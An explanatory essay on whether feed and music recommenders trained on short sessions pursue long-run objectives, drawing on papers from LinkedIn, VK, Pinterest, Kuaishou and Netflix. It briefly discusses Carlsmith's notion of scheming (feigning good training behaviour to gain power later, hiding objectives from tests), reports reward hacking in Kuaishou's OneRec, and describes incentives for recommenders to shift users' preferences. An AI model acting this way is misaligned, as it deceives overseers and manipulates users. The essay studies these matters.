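# Whether an AI system optimising user engagement in short sessions can have meaningful long-run objectives

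## What a feed system optimises, and what would count as a long-run objective

A feed recommender is software that chooses and orders the posts, videos or songs a person sees in an app. A session is one visit to the app, from opening it to leaving it, and may last only a few minutes. During a session the software records engagement, which means measured activity such as clicks, likes, comments and watch time. Companies also track retention, which means whether users come back and how soon. Engagement is much easier to learn from because it arrives within seconds of a post appearing, while whether a user returns may take days or weeks to show. So it is not obvious that a system built on such quick feedback can pursue anything beyond the session. The answer depends partly on what the system computes and partly on what it means for software to have an objective.

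### One session, step by step

*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a paper by LinkedIn engineers, describes Feed SR, the ranking model that handles most of the feed traffic on a network of 1.2 billion members. When a member opens the feed, retrieval software gathers hundreds of candidate posts from inside and outside the member's network. For each post, Feed SR estimates how likely the member is to take each of several actions, including a "long dwell" (staying on the post past a set time) and a "contribution" (a like, comment or share). The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, sorts the posts by that sum, and applies a few business rules to make final adjustments, all within a few hundred milliseconds. Whatever the member then does with each post becomes a training label, and LinkedIn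 updates its ranking models daily on the newest labels.

Other large feeds follow the same outline. ByteDance's e-commerce recommendation team, in *OneTrans-V2* (2026), describes the typical industrial system as a cascade of retrieval, a rough first ranking and a finer second one. The notes that X (2026) released with the code of its For You feed list fifteen actions that the model predicts, from likes and replies to blocks and reports, and give the score as a plain sum:

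final score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights, so a post that seems likely to provoke them sinks.

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities in this formula, which are forecasts, from the weights, which are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. In 2023 X gave a reply a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5; the weights it published in August 2026 put a reply at 5.0. Under the 2023 weights, a post with a 2% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like scores 0.32, while a post with chances of 0.5% and 30% scores about 0.22. If the reply weight drops to 5.0 and the like weight stays at 0.5, the scores become 0.15 and 0.175, so the second post now ranks higher even though the forecasts are the same.

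Published code shows only part of how a feed system works, however. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version of X's repository backwards from the timeline that users see. They found 13 points at which running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that the release leaves out, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. An outsider can learn from a scoring formula which actions count, but not how training gave credit for them. LinkedIn's paper is more helpful because it also covers the training.

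### Reward, discount factor and horizon

The vocabulary for time in such systems comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. A policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that turns what the system knows about a user into a choice of items. The reward is the number that training tries to make large. A discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts against an immediate one, so that training aims at the total

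r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The horizon is how far ahead this sum runs before it stops.

Suppose a video app can open tonight's session with a shouting match or a cooking lesson. If it shows the shouting match, the user watches for 10 minutes tonight but comes away irritated and watches for only 2 minutes tomorrow. If it shows the lesson, the user watches for 7 minutes tonight and 8 tomorrow. With the discount factor γ at 0, only tonight's minutes count, so training favours the shouting match by 10 to 7. With γ at 0.9, the shouting match scores 10 + 1.8 = 11.8 and the lesson scores 7 + 7.2 = 14.2, so training favours the lesson. The two choices tie at γ = 0.5. If the horizon ends with tonight's session, γ makes no difference because tomorrow's minutes are not counted.

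A discount factor also doesn't show how far-sighted a system is unless we know the length of a step. If a step is a session, a γ of 0.9 gives a visit ten sessions away about a third of full weight. If a step is a single post, and the user scrolls through fifty posts a visit, the same γ gives the next visit about half of one per cent of full weight, which is too little to make the system far-sighted in any useful sense.

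A system is myopic when it trains or acts only for the immediate reward. LinkedIn's ranker is close to purely myopic, although strictly it has no reward of this kind. The network is trained to make accurate predictions, and sorting posts by those predictions produces a policy. The combination behaves like a policy with γ at 0, since each post is ranked only on the member's predicted reactions to that post. Hertel and colleagues even shuffle the order of posts within each session in the training data. They do this because a long look at one post predicts long looks at others in the same visit, and the model had been relying on labels that would not yet exist when it had to rank a live feed. But the shuffle also hides which post came first, which makes it even harder for the model to learn that an early post can set up a later one.

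The ranker's input covers up to 1,000 of the posts that a member has seen over the past year, along with what the member did with each. This history helps to predict whether the member will like a given post, but the training labels don't include the member's behaviour next month. Suppose two posts have the same predicted chances of a like and a long dwell, but one will put the member off the whole site within weeks. The ranker scores them equally, however much history it uses. Conversely, a system with no stored history could optimise for the long run if its training credited each choice with the visits that followed.

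Some cases are harder to classify. For example, X's model predicts whether a user will follow an author, and a follow changes what the user sees for months, but the score counts it only when it happens. If X's engineers give follows a large weight because follows bring people back, the engineers are the ones planning for the long run. The ranker would keep promoting posts that earn follows long after follows stopped bringing people back.

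### Four places where an objective might sit

People who say that a feed seeks their long-term attention could mean any of four things, and the evidence for each is different.

The reward or scoring rule that engineers specify is the easiest kind of objective to check. LinkedIn's rule assigns weights to dwelling on, liking, commenting on and sharing posts, and includes nothing that happens after the visit.

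The behaviour that training produces can serve a long-run outcome that is not in the rule. Suppose that posts from close colleagues draw many comments, and that conversations with colleagues also bring members back. The ranker will then raise retention by predicting comments well. Judged only by its results, the feed would seem to be optimising for next week's visit.

A stronger claim is that the model has an internal goal, meaning that something in the network represents a future outcome and steers the model's choices towards it. We can't tell whether this is true from the reward alone. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a study of whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, points out that reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded actions more likely but leaves open what objective, if any, this creates inside the model. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a model is rewarded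 for collecting gold coins and learns to collect gold things in general. Its behaviour looks the same either way in training, where coins are the only gold things around, and the difference shows only when gold cupcakes are easier to get. The design of LinkedIn's ranker doesn't require an internal goal, short-run or long-run, since the network outputs probabilities and a separate formula makes the choices.

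Finally, the company has aims. LinkedIn's stated mission is to make professionals more productive and successful, and its engineers judge a new ranker by comparing it live with the current one. One such ranker, Feed SR, raised time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52% against the model it replaced, and the company kept it. Company aims also reach the feed through rules outside the trained model. *Recommended Selves* (2026) describes a user whose top-ranked posts all come from one creator. The platform may reorder them for variety, typically because variety is good for engagement in the long run. X has a component that lowers the scores of repeated authors. A firm can therefore pursue aims over years even when every model it runs optimises only for the next post.

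### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode" in reinforcement learning and warns against inferring a model's horizon from what engineers call an episode. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that engineers have chosen to treat as an episode, giving reward at the end, such as a game of chess, a conversation with a chatbot, or a session with a feed. The incentivised episode is the period after an action over which training directly penalises the model for ignoring consequences. A consequence falls within it only if it can happen early enough to influence one of the small adjustments that training makes to the network. A six-month training run therefore cannot directly penalise a model for ignoring consequences that come more than six months after an action, and the incentivised episode may be far shorter than that.

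Engineers at a video app might log each session as one episode. If they reward the policy for minutes watched in that session, and credit those minutes only to choices made within it, the logged episode matches the period over which training optimises. They might also add a bonus to the session's reward whenever the user opens the app again within a day. Each session is still logged as one episode, but training now penalises choices that make the user less likely to return in that time. LinkedIn's ranker has the opposite mismatch. Its labels attach to single posts, so training optimises over a period shorter than the visit. The horizon in Carlsmith's example is limited because training ends in July, but LinkedIn updates its models every day, so only the way training assigns credit limits the horizon.

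An action's effect on later rewards is not enough to lengthen the incentivised episode. Carlsmith imagines an agent that can, each day, either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, where each day counts as an episode. He tentatively thinks that the plainest form of policy-gradient training, which nudges a policy towards the actions that earned more, would not teach the agent to pass the points on, even though doing so would earn more over the run. Each update compares only the options open on that day, and taking the point always earns one more than giving it up. The update gives no credit to the previous day's choice for the points it passed on. Other training methods can behave differently, as Krueger and colleagues found in experiments in 2020.

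Engineers who do not want to wait weeks to see whether a user returns can reward a recommender today based on a forecast that the user will. This does not lengthen the incentivised episode, because Carlsmith counts only consequences that have actually occurred before the update. But Carlsmith also notes that such forecasts are one way that training on short episodes can produce a far-sighted system. The length of the incentivised episode is therefore good evidence of what training directly pushes for, but weaker evidence of what the trained system will pursue.

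### What it takes to have a goal

People who knew exactly how a recommender was trained could still disagree about whether it has goals or merely produces effects. One account from philosophy and another from AI research help clarify the question.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett explains goals in terms of prediction. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) argues that a person playing against a good chess computer can predict its next move by asking which move would be most rational, given the rules and the goal of winning. He calls this the intentional stance. Predicting the move from the physics of the computer's circuits (the physical stance) or from its program (the design stance) is hopeless in practice. The choice to adopt the intentional stance is practical, but Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, adds that whether it succeeds is an objective fact, and that a system has beliefs and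 desires in the full sense if the stance predicts its behaviour reliably and extensively.

Dennett uses the example of a lectern to answer the objection that this is too generous. We could say that the lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world, and it would stay put as predicted, but we already knew that it would not move. Much talk about feeds is uninformative in the same way. Saying that LinkedIn's ranker wants its members to flourish over a lifetime does not help us predict anything that we could not predict from its scoring formula. A claim about a long-run goal is useful only if it predicts different choices from those a short-run goal would lead to, as it does with the shouting match and the cooking lesson.

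*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it would not adjust if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. The paper's main example of an agent is a mouse in the middle of an icy strip of three squares. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore finds the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and going left 30%, so the mouse goes right. If the cheese were moved so that it was usually on the left, and the mouse learned of this, it would go left.

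The method also separates ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that position mattered to it only as a means to cheese. The same experiment could, in principle, show whether a feed system treats a return visit as an end or only as a means to more watch time.

Under this definition, the answer depends on what one counts as part of the system. A thermostat will not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat is an agent only when taken together with its design process. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to most policies trained by reinforcement learning. The policy is frozen once training stops, so they count the whole training process as the agent. Dennett could still attribute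 a goal to a frozen policy as long as doing so predicted its behaviour well, whereas Kenton and colleagues generally would not. Feeds with daily updates are harder to classify, because the network that serves a member today cannot adapt but its successor tomorrow can.

Kenton and colleagues also show how easy it is to misjudge a recommender's incentives on paper. Everitt and colleagues had proposed in 2021 that a recommender should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than the user's real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to shift the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on how the user model was built. If engineers fitted it to past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations changes the model's predictions, and through them the policy. The system would then be adapting to its own influence on people. A diagram of the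 objective does not show this, so one also needs to know how each part of the system was trained.

### The test

Together, the two accounts give a two-part test. The first part is whether the system would give up reward now for some later outcome, which comes from Dennett's requirement that attributing a goal should yield new predictions. The second is whether it would stop if that outcome no longer followed, which comes from Kenton and colleagues' requirement that the system should adapt. "Long-run objective" will mean an outcome beyond the current session for which a system would give up reward now. The second part of the test shows whether that outcome is the reason for the sacrifice, and which component of the system responds to it.

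In the video example, a policy that opens with the cooking lesson gives up 3 minutes tonight for 6 more tomorrow, so it passes the first part. Suppose the app then starts sending a reminder that brings every user back for 8 minutes tomorrow, whatever they watched tonight. With γ at 0.9, the shouting match is now worth 10 + 7.2 = 17.2 and the lesson 7 + 7.2 = 14.2. A system that was giving up minutes tonight to get more tomorrow should switch to the shouting match once it has had time to learn. If it still shows the lesson after that, something else was producing the choice, perhaps a fixed rule or a pattern learned from old data.

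A rule that marks down repeated authors makes the feed give up some predicted engagement now for more later, as a system with a long-run objective would. If variety stopped helping, the rule would stay in place until an engineer removed it, so the trained ranker alone fails the second part of the test. The ranker and its engineers together pass, so the long-run objective belongs to the company.

The test is limited because a system may never meet a case in which immediate and later results conflict, and then somebody has to construct one. A sufficiently capable model that recognised the test might also hide its objective, a possibility that Carlsmith takes seriously for advanced AI. This is unlikely for a network that outputs click probabilities.

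The length of a system's objectives matters beyond the design of feeds because long-run objectives are a less remote possibility for more capable systems. Familiar arguments that an AI might seek power, or hide its aims until it is safe to act on them, assume that it has goals beyond its current task. Scheming, as Carlsmith defines it, means performing well in training in order to gain power later. That makes sense only for a model whose goals outlast the episode, since later power would not serve goals that end with the session. Whether short-run goals are therefore safe is disputed.

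## A music recommender trained on single sessions

In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) describe a music recommender they built at AI VK, the AI division of the Russian internet company VK. It handles the retrieval step, picking promising tracks from a huge catalogue. Its training credits each choice with what follows in the same session but nothing after the session ends, so its objective extends past the next item, unlike LinkedIn's.

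### The reward and how far it reaches

The training data is *Yambda-5B* (Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of 4.79 billion listens, likes and dislikes from 1 million users of the streaming service Yandex.Music over about 11 months. A flag on each event shows whether the user found the track alone or the service recommended it, and recommendations account for 48.74% of listens. Matveev and colleagues use the flag to split each user's history into sessions, which are unbroken runs of recommended tracks. Searching for a song ends the session, but the search stays in the history.

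At each step the state is the user's history so far and the action is the next track. The reward is

r = (1 if the user likes the track, otherwise 0) + 0.1 × (share of the track heard)

One like therefore counts as much as ten full plays. But users like only 1.13% of tracks, so likes add about 0.011 per track on average. Listening to a third of every track adds three times as much, so in practice the system learns mostly from listening.

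Training tries to maximise the usual discounted sum of rewards, called the return. For the track at step t it is

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … , stopping at the last track of the session

with the discount factor γ at 0.9. If every track earned a reward of 1 and the session never ended, this sum would come to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the effective horizon is about ten tracks. The textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers another way to read the number: the system plans as if each track had a one-in-ten chance of being the last. The weights fade gradually, and a reward twenty tracks ahead still counts for about 12% of an immediate one. At three or four minutes a track, nearly nine tenths of the total weight falls within a little over an hour.

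In a made-up example, the system can play either a familiar hit or an unfamiliar song. The user hears all of the hit (reward 0.10), then grows bored and hears half of each of the next five tracks (0.05 each). The user hears only 60% of the unfamiliar song (0.06), but it sets a mood, and the user hears 80% of each of the next five tracks (0.08 each). The discounted return is 0.284 for the hit and 0.355 for the unfamiliar song, so training favours the unfamiliar song even though its immediate reward is 0.04 lower.

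### How training passes credit back

The method is REINFORCE, one of the oldest ways to train a policy. For each recommended track in the logs, it adjusts the network to make that track more likely after that history, and the size of the adjustment depends on the return. All the rewards here are zero or positive, so tracks compete. Those with larger returns gain probability at the expense of the rest. In symbols, the update follows

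average over sessions of Σₜ γᵗ wₜ Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | xₜ)

where π(aₜ | xₜ) is the probability that the policy picks track aₜ given history xₜ, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the network to raise it. Rₜ is what makes the system look ahead, since it carries the rewards of later tracks back to an earlier choice. The factor γᵗ gives less weight to updates from late in a session.

The weight wₜ corrects for the fact that a different recommender chose the tracks in the logs. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) showed why this matters with a small simulation at YouTube, described in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*. Ten items were worth 1 to 10 points, and the old system showed the worst items most often. Without a correction, the new policy learned to favour the middling items and chose the best one less than 5% of the time. With the correction, it learned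 to choose the best item every time.

The correction divides the new policy's probability of choosing a track by the old policy's. Chen and colleagues used this ratio for the current track only. But a track's return also depends on the tracks that came after it, which the old recommender also chose. Matveev and colleagues therefore multiply the ratios for up to ten consecutive tracks. They cap the product at 0.5 to keep a few unusual sessions from dominating, so in effect the correction only gives less weight to sequences that the new policy would be less than half as likely as the old one to produce.

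### What the offline results show

Matveev and colleagues compare their system with two short-sighted systems with the same architecture, data and computing budget. One learns to predict whichever recommended track came next. The other learns only from tracks that the user liked or heard in full. The researchers held back the last week of data for testing and estimated each policy's average session return in three ways.

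| Training objective | Reweighted logs | Simulated user | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next track | 1.3065 | 0.5279 | 0.6046 |
| Next liked or fully heard track | 1.3317 | 0.5384 | 0.6184 |
| Session return (REINFORCE) | 1.4677 | 0.5395 | 0.6306 |

The first method reweights the logged rewards using ratios like those in training. The second lets the policy choose tracks for a simulated user, a network trained to predict likes and listening. The third, called doubly robust, combines the first two so that errors in one can partly cancel errors in the other. REINFORCE ranks first under all three methods.

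The estimated returns are less trustworthy than the ranking of the policies. The old recommender's actual return in the test data was 0.5855. Reweighting gives every policy an implausibly high estimate, more than double that figure, which the researchers attribute to the cap on the weights and an imperfect estimate of the old recommender's choices. The estimates from the simulated user are below 0.5855 for all three policies, so either the simulation underestimates returns or the new policies are worse than the recommender they learned from. Estimating the old recommender's return by the same method would help settle this, but the paper does not report such an estimate. The combined estimates are closest to the logged return. On that measure, REINFORCE beats the better of its rivals by 2%, but the paper gives no margin of error.

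It is also unclear how much of that 2% comes from looking ahead. REINFORCE without the correction scores 0.6130 on the combined estimate, below the system trained on liked and fully heard tracks, so rewarding the whole session was not enough by itself. The cleanest comparison would be the same method with γ at 0, which the paper does not include. Another check covered tracks that began the worst 5% of session returns. The REINFORCE system ranked these among its top 100 suggestions less often than the next-track system did (26.5% against 28.1%), but the system trained on liked and fully heard tracks, which does not look ahead, did so slightly less often still (26.3%).

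Offline estimates are useful for choosing what to test. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes the usual practice as eliminating most candidates with offline estimates and testing only the remaining ones in a live experiment. But these estimates can't establish how people would respond to sequences of tracks they have never heard, and Matveev and colleagues name the lack of a live test as their study's main limitation. Even a perfect estimate of session return wouldn't show whether anyone came back the next day.

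### Simulating the user before choosing

The system also looks ahead before choosing a track. Starting from the user's history, the policy picks a track, the simulated user responds with a predicted like and listening share, and both go into the history. This repeats for up to eight tracks. The system generates many such sequences, adds up the discounted reward in each, and plays only the first track of the sequence with the highest total. It then repeats the process to choose the next track.

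Simulating more futures raised the predicted returns of all three policies. With this procedure, the policy trained on liked and fully heard tracks slightly overtook REINFORCE. The planning procedure can therefore make a system plan ahead even when its network learned only from immediate feedback, and inspecting only the network's training would not reveal this.

The paper acknowledges that the gain may not carry over to real listeners, because the same simulated user both chose the futures and scored them. Choosing the highest of many predictions tends to select some overestimates. The planning also aims only to make the next few tracks go well. The model predicts only likes and listening, so the simulated user can't close the app or reopen it the next day.

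### Where the credit stops

This system has an objective beyond the next track, according to the two-part test. It gives up reward on one track for more on later ones, as with the unfamiliar song. It should also stop doing so when the later benefit disappears. Suppose the app followed the first recommendation with a fixed playlist that users enjoyed equally whatever came before it. The hit would then have the higher return, and retraining should bring the policy back to recommending it. Matveev and colleagues did not test this, so it is only a prediction from the update rule.

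Later visits do not count towards a session's return. If the hit would bring the user back tomorrow for twenty more tracks and the unfamiliar song would not, today's returns would still be 0.284 and 0.355, and training would still favour the unfamiliar song. If two users hear the same tracks for the same time, their sessions look the same in training, even if one leaves happy and returns in the morning while the other leaves annoyed and cancels.

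In the paper, a session ends when the user chooses a track independently, with no stated limit on the time between tracks. If someone stops on Monday night and resumes the recommended stream on Tuesday, the two visits might count as one session. Tuesday's first rewards would then be credited to the recommender's last few choices on Monday, and the incentivised episode, in Carlsmith's sense, would accidentally extend past the visit. With a discount factor of 0.9 per track, the effect would fade quickly, and since the data includes timestamps, a limit on the gap between tracks would remove it.

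The data would in any case be of little use for learning what makes people quit. Ploshkin and colleagues included only users who were active both in the first ten months and in the period after that, so anyone who quit early is missing.

### Live systems with short horizons

*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from Pinterest that looking ahead within a session works on real people. It describes a policy for a video feed, trained on episodes that each cover one session and end when the user exits. The discount factor is 0.75, so the effective horizon is about four videos, and a reward ten videos ahead counts less than 6% as much as an immediate one. The policy learned in a simulator built from Pinterest's existing prediction model, and its reward for each video was the predicted chance that the user would save it.

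A live test on 40 million users compared the look-ahead policy with one that always showed the video with the highest immediate chance of a save. The look-ahead policy raised saves by 3.69%, videos watched by 8.85%, and watches of ten seconds or more by 15.81%. Both policies optimised saves and differed mainly in how far ahead they looked, so this is better evidence for look-ahead than the AI VK estimates. The baseline was fairly weak, though, and a ranker that also gave weight to watching might have closed some of the gap. The simulator had correctly predicted increases in saves and videos watched, but its estimates of 4.8% and 2.9% were inaccurate.

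Watching probably rose more than saving because it was a means to saving. An exit ends the episode and every later chance of a save, so the policy can get more saves by keeping people watching. Training doesn't reward it for bringing them back for another session. Ben Ayed and colleagues describe their results as long-term engagement but leave optimising across sessions to future work.

YouTube's earlier system shows how much the meaning of that phrase can vary. Chen and colleagues set out to maximise each user's "long term satisfaction". Their recommender, one of several that proposed videos to a separate ranker, trained on a "long term reward" added up over 4 to 10 hours. Oddly, this reaches further beyond the session than the newer systems do. Because the window is measured in hours rather than sessions, a video at lunchtime could get credit for a second visit that evening, but not for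 one the next day.

Their live tests do not show whether the longer window helped, since the old and new versions in each test used the same reward. The tests mainly evaluated the corrections for logged data. For instance, the version adapted to recommending several videos at once raised viewing time by 0.85%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that each improved version became the baseline for the next, so the gains cannot simply be added up. YouTube has since deployed a ranker that, according to *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), directly optimises long-term user satisfaction. Given the 2018 example, that description alone is weak evidence that the ranker optimises over weeks.

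### Reinforcement learning without look-ahead

A system can use reinforcement learning without looking ahead. Matveev and colleagues argue that this is true of OneRec, a recommender that the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou runs on part of its traffic. They say its reinforcement learning aligns it with a reward model, which is in effect the ranker, and does not optimise long-term reward.

Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) supports them. OneRec generates a batch of candidate videos for a user, and a second network scores each one on predicted clicks, likes, viewing and so on. Training then makes the videos that beat the batch average more likely. The calculation includes no later videos, so training doesn't reward giving up engagement now to gain more later. OneRec therefore fails the first part of the test even within a session. The score can also rise without the result it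 is meant to predict. In one experiment that used predicted viewing as the reward, letting the model learn from its own latest output raised the prediction by 5.61% but time in the app by only 0.04%. The report attributes this to slight reward hacking, meaning that the model had learned to exploit flaws in the score.

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) adds a reward based on real user behaviour. A video earns +1 if the user plays it for a long time relative to their history with videos of similar length, −1 if they mark it as disliked, and 0 otherwise. This answers part of the criticism because the reward no longer comes only from a model, but each reward still covers a single video.

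Kuaishou considers longer-term results when it decides which versions of the recommender to keep. It judged the first OneRec in a week-long live test on time in the app and on LT7, a seven-day measure of user "lifetime". LT7 rose by 0.05% on the main app when the reward model also helped to select the final videos. The engineers chose playing time as the reward for V2 partly because it tracks LT7 closely. The policy itself is trained only on whether a video held someone's attention. Kuaishou has also built a separate system that rewards bringing users back sooner.

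## Recommenders rewarded now for visits expected later

If training counts only what happens during a session, engineers could instead treat a whole month of a user's activity as one episode and credit each recommendation with everything that follows. But reinforcement learning needs more data as episodes get longer, and most of what a user does in a month has little to do with any single recommendation. Engineers could also keep the episode to one short session and add to its reward an estimate of what the user will do after leaving. Training can then favour recommendations that seem likely to bring people back without waiting to see whether they do.

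### Winning every session and losing visits

Mazoure, Mineiro and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, developed the second remedy in a method they call Short Horizon Policy Improvement (SHPI). They consider an online shop that wants as many purchases a month as possible, and split that total into three factors:

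reward per month = (reward per recommendation) × (recommendations per session) × (sessions per month)

A recommender trained on immediate purchases raises the share of recommendations that lead to a sale, even if that lowers the number of recommendations per session and the number of visits. Suppose half of a shop's recommendations lead to a sale, each session has room for two, and a user visits three times a month. The shop sells that user three items a month. If only 40% led to a sale but the user visited five times, it would sell four.

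Training on whole sessions addresses the first two factors but not the third. In the paper's illustration, a user could visit a shop up to five times a month, with different needs, and each visit has room for two recommendations. The shop's existing system recommends items at random. It sells little, but users see the whole range and come back when they need something else. A one-step learner trained on that system's logs finds two items that sell half the time and shows nothing else. A learner trained on sessions finds the items that meet the user's current need and makes a sale in every session. But its users never see the rest of the stock, so two of the five visits never happen.

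The session-trained policy would be optimal if visits arrived at the same rate whatever the shop recommended. Its training data came from the random system's visitors, and the training does not account for the different visitors that another policy would have.

### Why a forecast can replace a long horizon

The fix relies on a value function, which gives the total future reward to expect from a given state, such as a user's current profile and history. Write V*(x) for the value of state x under the best possible policy. It satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

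V*(x) = max over actions a of [ r(x, a) + γ × expected V*(x′) ]

Here r(x, a) is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor and x′ is the next state. The best total reward from state x is the immediate reward for the best first action plus the discounted best total from the state that follows. The action with the largest value in the brackets is therefore the first action in the best long-run plan.

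If a learner maximises only its immediate reward, and that reward is changed to r(x, a) + γV*(x′), it will choose the action with the largest value in the brackets. It does this in every state, so the one-step learner learns the policy that is optimal over the whole month. It does no planning, since the value function already contains the results of planning.

Suppose the shop can show item A or item B. Item A sells with probability 0.5 and leads to two later visits on average. Item B sells with probability 0.3 and leads to three. Each later visit is worth 0.5 of a sale, ignoring discounting. Without the bonus for later visits, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.3, so the learner shows A. With the bonus, A scores 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5 and B scores 0.3 + 3 × 0.5 = 1.8, so the learner shows B. It gives up 0.2 of a sale now for an extra visit worth 0.5, and would go back to A if a visit were worth less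 than 0.2.

The difficulty is that nobody knows V*, since calculating it would mean already having found the best policy. Mazoure and colleagues instead estimate the value function of the old recommender that produced the logs, which they write Vᵘ (with the Greek letter μ for the old policy). They fit it so that the value of each logged state comes close to the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the next state. SHPI then scores a choice by

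(discounted rewards over the next k steps) + γᵏ × Vᵘ(state after k steps) − Vᵘ(state now)

with k set to roughly the length of a session. The last term is the same for every choice, so it doesn't affect which one wins. If Vᵘ is zero everywhere, this becomes ordinary session-based learning, and if k is also 1, it becomes the one-step learner that shows only two items.

Using the old policy's values introduces a bias, because Vᵘ measures what a user will be worth if the old recommender takes over again after this session. Suppose the old recommender was so poor that a visit was worth only 0.1 of a sale. Item A would then score 0.7 and item B 0.6, so the learner would show A. But B would be the right choice under a better recommender that could make each visit worth 0.5 of a sale. When SHPI learns from live users, it can re-estimate Vᵘ as the policy improves, which should reduce this bias. The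 version that learns only from old logs can't do this because it gets no new data.

The paper also gives a worst-case guarantee for errors in the forecast. If the estimate is within ε of V* in every state, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most

ε × (1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)²

where λ = (k − 1)T / ((T − 1)k) and T is the length of the whole task. With γ at 0.9 and a task of 30 steps, the limit is 100ε for a one-step learner, about 14ε if k is 3, and ε if k is 30. A learner that sees more real rewards before the forecast takes over is less exposed to the forecast's errors. But a larger k also makes each score harder to estimate from limited data, which is why the researchers settle on session length.

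SHPI lets recommendations affect how often users come but assumes that users' preferences stay the same, so it leaves out the possibility that item B brings people back by changing what they want. Mazoure and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that a recommender trained on cumulative engagement can gain by changing users so that they engage more later, and that under weak conditions a long enough horizon always creates such an incentive. Shortening the learner's horizon does not remove this incentive if a bonus rewards it for expected later visits. With a perfect bonus, a one-step learner makes the same choices as a month-long planner.

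### Results in simulation

The paper tests SHPI on four simulated tasks. In each, the researchers trained a recommender, mixed random choices into its behaviour to collect logs, and trained the competing methods on those logs alone.

In the first task, ten possible actions gradually shift a user's profile, and the reward depends on the accumulated result. The second uses RecoGym, a public simulator of product recommendation, to which the team added a long-term reward that depends on every product clicked so far. For the third, they built a simulator from 120,000 interactions by 10,000 users of a live service, with the likelihood of renewing a subscription as the long-term outcome. The fourth simulates HIV treatment, where the benefits of a drug schedule also arrive late. Average scores on the first three were:

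| Method | Synthetic profile task | RecoGym | Subscription simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy that produced the logs | 77 | −0.13 | −0.69 |
| One-step bandit | – | −0.02 | −1.53 |
| One-step network with reweighted logs | – | 0.25 | −0.98 |
| Standard offline reinforcement learning | 2,669 | 0.08 | −1.02 |
| SHPI | 8,346 | 0.33 | −0.29 |

SHPI's subscription result is the most impressive, since every other method did worse than the recommender it was meant to improve. Its lead in RecoGym is less secure, because the runner-up, which looks only one step ahead, trails by 0.08, about half the standard deviation of either score. The figures for the synthetic task come from random logs. When the logs came from a better recommender, standard reinforcement learning almost caught up, with 8,233 against SHPI's 8,411. In the HIV simulator, SHPI learned better from random logs than from those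 of a policy closer to the optimum, which the researchers describe as an instability. This is probably because logs from a good policy contain too few of the alternatives it rejected.

In another RecoGym experiment, the researchers trained SHPI on clicks instead of the long-term reward, and its long-term score fell from 0.33 to 0.02, below the 0.11 of a plain bandit trained on clicks. SHPI can pass a long-run outcome back into a short session, but somebody has to supply a reward that measures that outcome.

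### Netflix's weighted examples

Netflix has tried a simpler version of the idea on real members. Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026), in *GenRec*, describe a ranker built on a large language model. Software writes out a member's viewing history and current context as text, and the model reads it and scores every title in the catalogue in a single pass. It learns from titles that members actually engaged with. Left at that, the training could favour binge-watching over discovery, or immediate clicks over retention, so Netflix gives each example a weight:

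loss = − Σ wᵢ log p(titleᵢ | historyᵢ)

Separate reward models, fitted to historical data, set these weights. They estimate how strongly each kind of engagement correlates with long-term outcomes, and give more weight to the kinds that encourage members to return, explore more of the catalogue or keep watching over time. Other rewards adjust the balance between films, games and live events for business reasons.

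Of 160 members with nearly identical histories, say 100 play a talent show and 60 play a drama. With equal weights, the model learns probabilities of 62.5% and 37.5% and ranks the talent show first. If the reward models give each play of the drama twice the weight, its 60 plays count as 120. The model then learns about 45% for the talent show and 55% for the drama, and ranks the drama first even though fewer of these members would choose it tonight. The weights serve the same purpose as those in X's scoring formula, but here a model estimates them from what members did later.

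In an earlier post, *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, Netflix engineers Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) call optimising for retention alone impractical and propose a proxy reward calculated from actions such as playing, finishing and rating a title. But a member may take several weeks to finish a series, and a recommender that waited for the result would be out of date by then. Netflix therefore predicts the missing feedback from what the member has done so far and trains on a mixture of observed and predicted actions.

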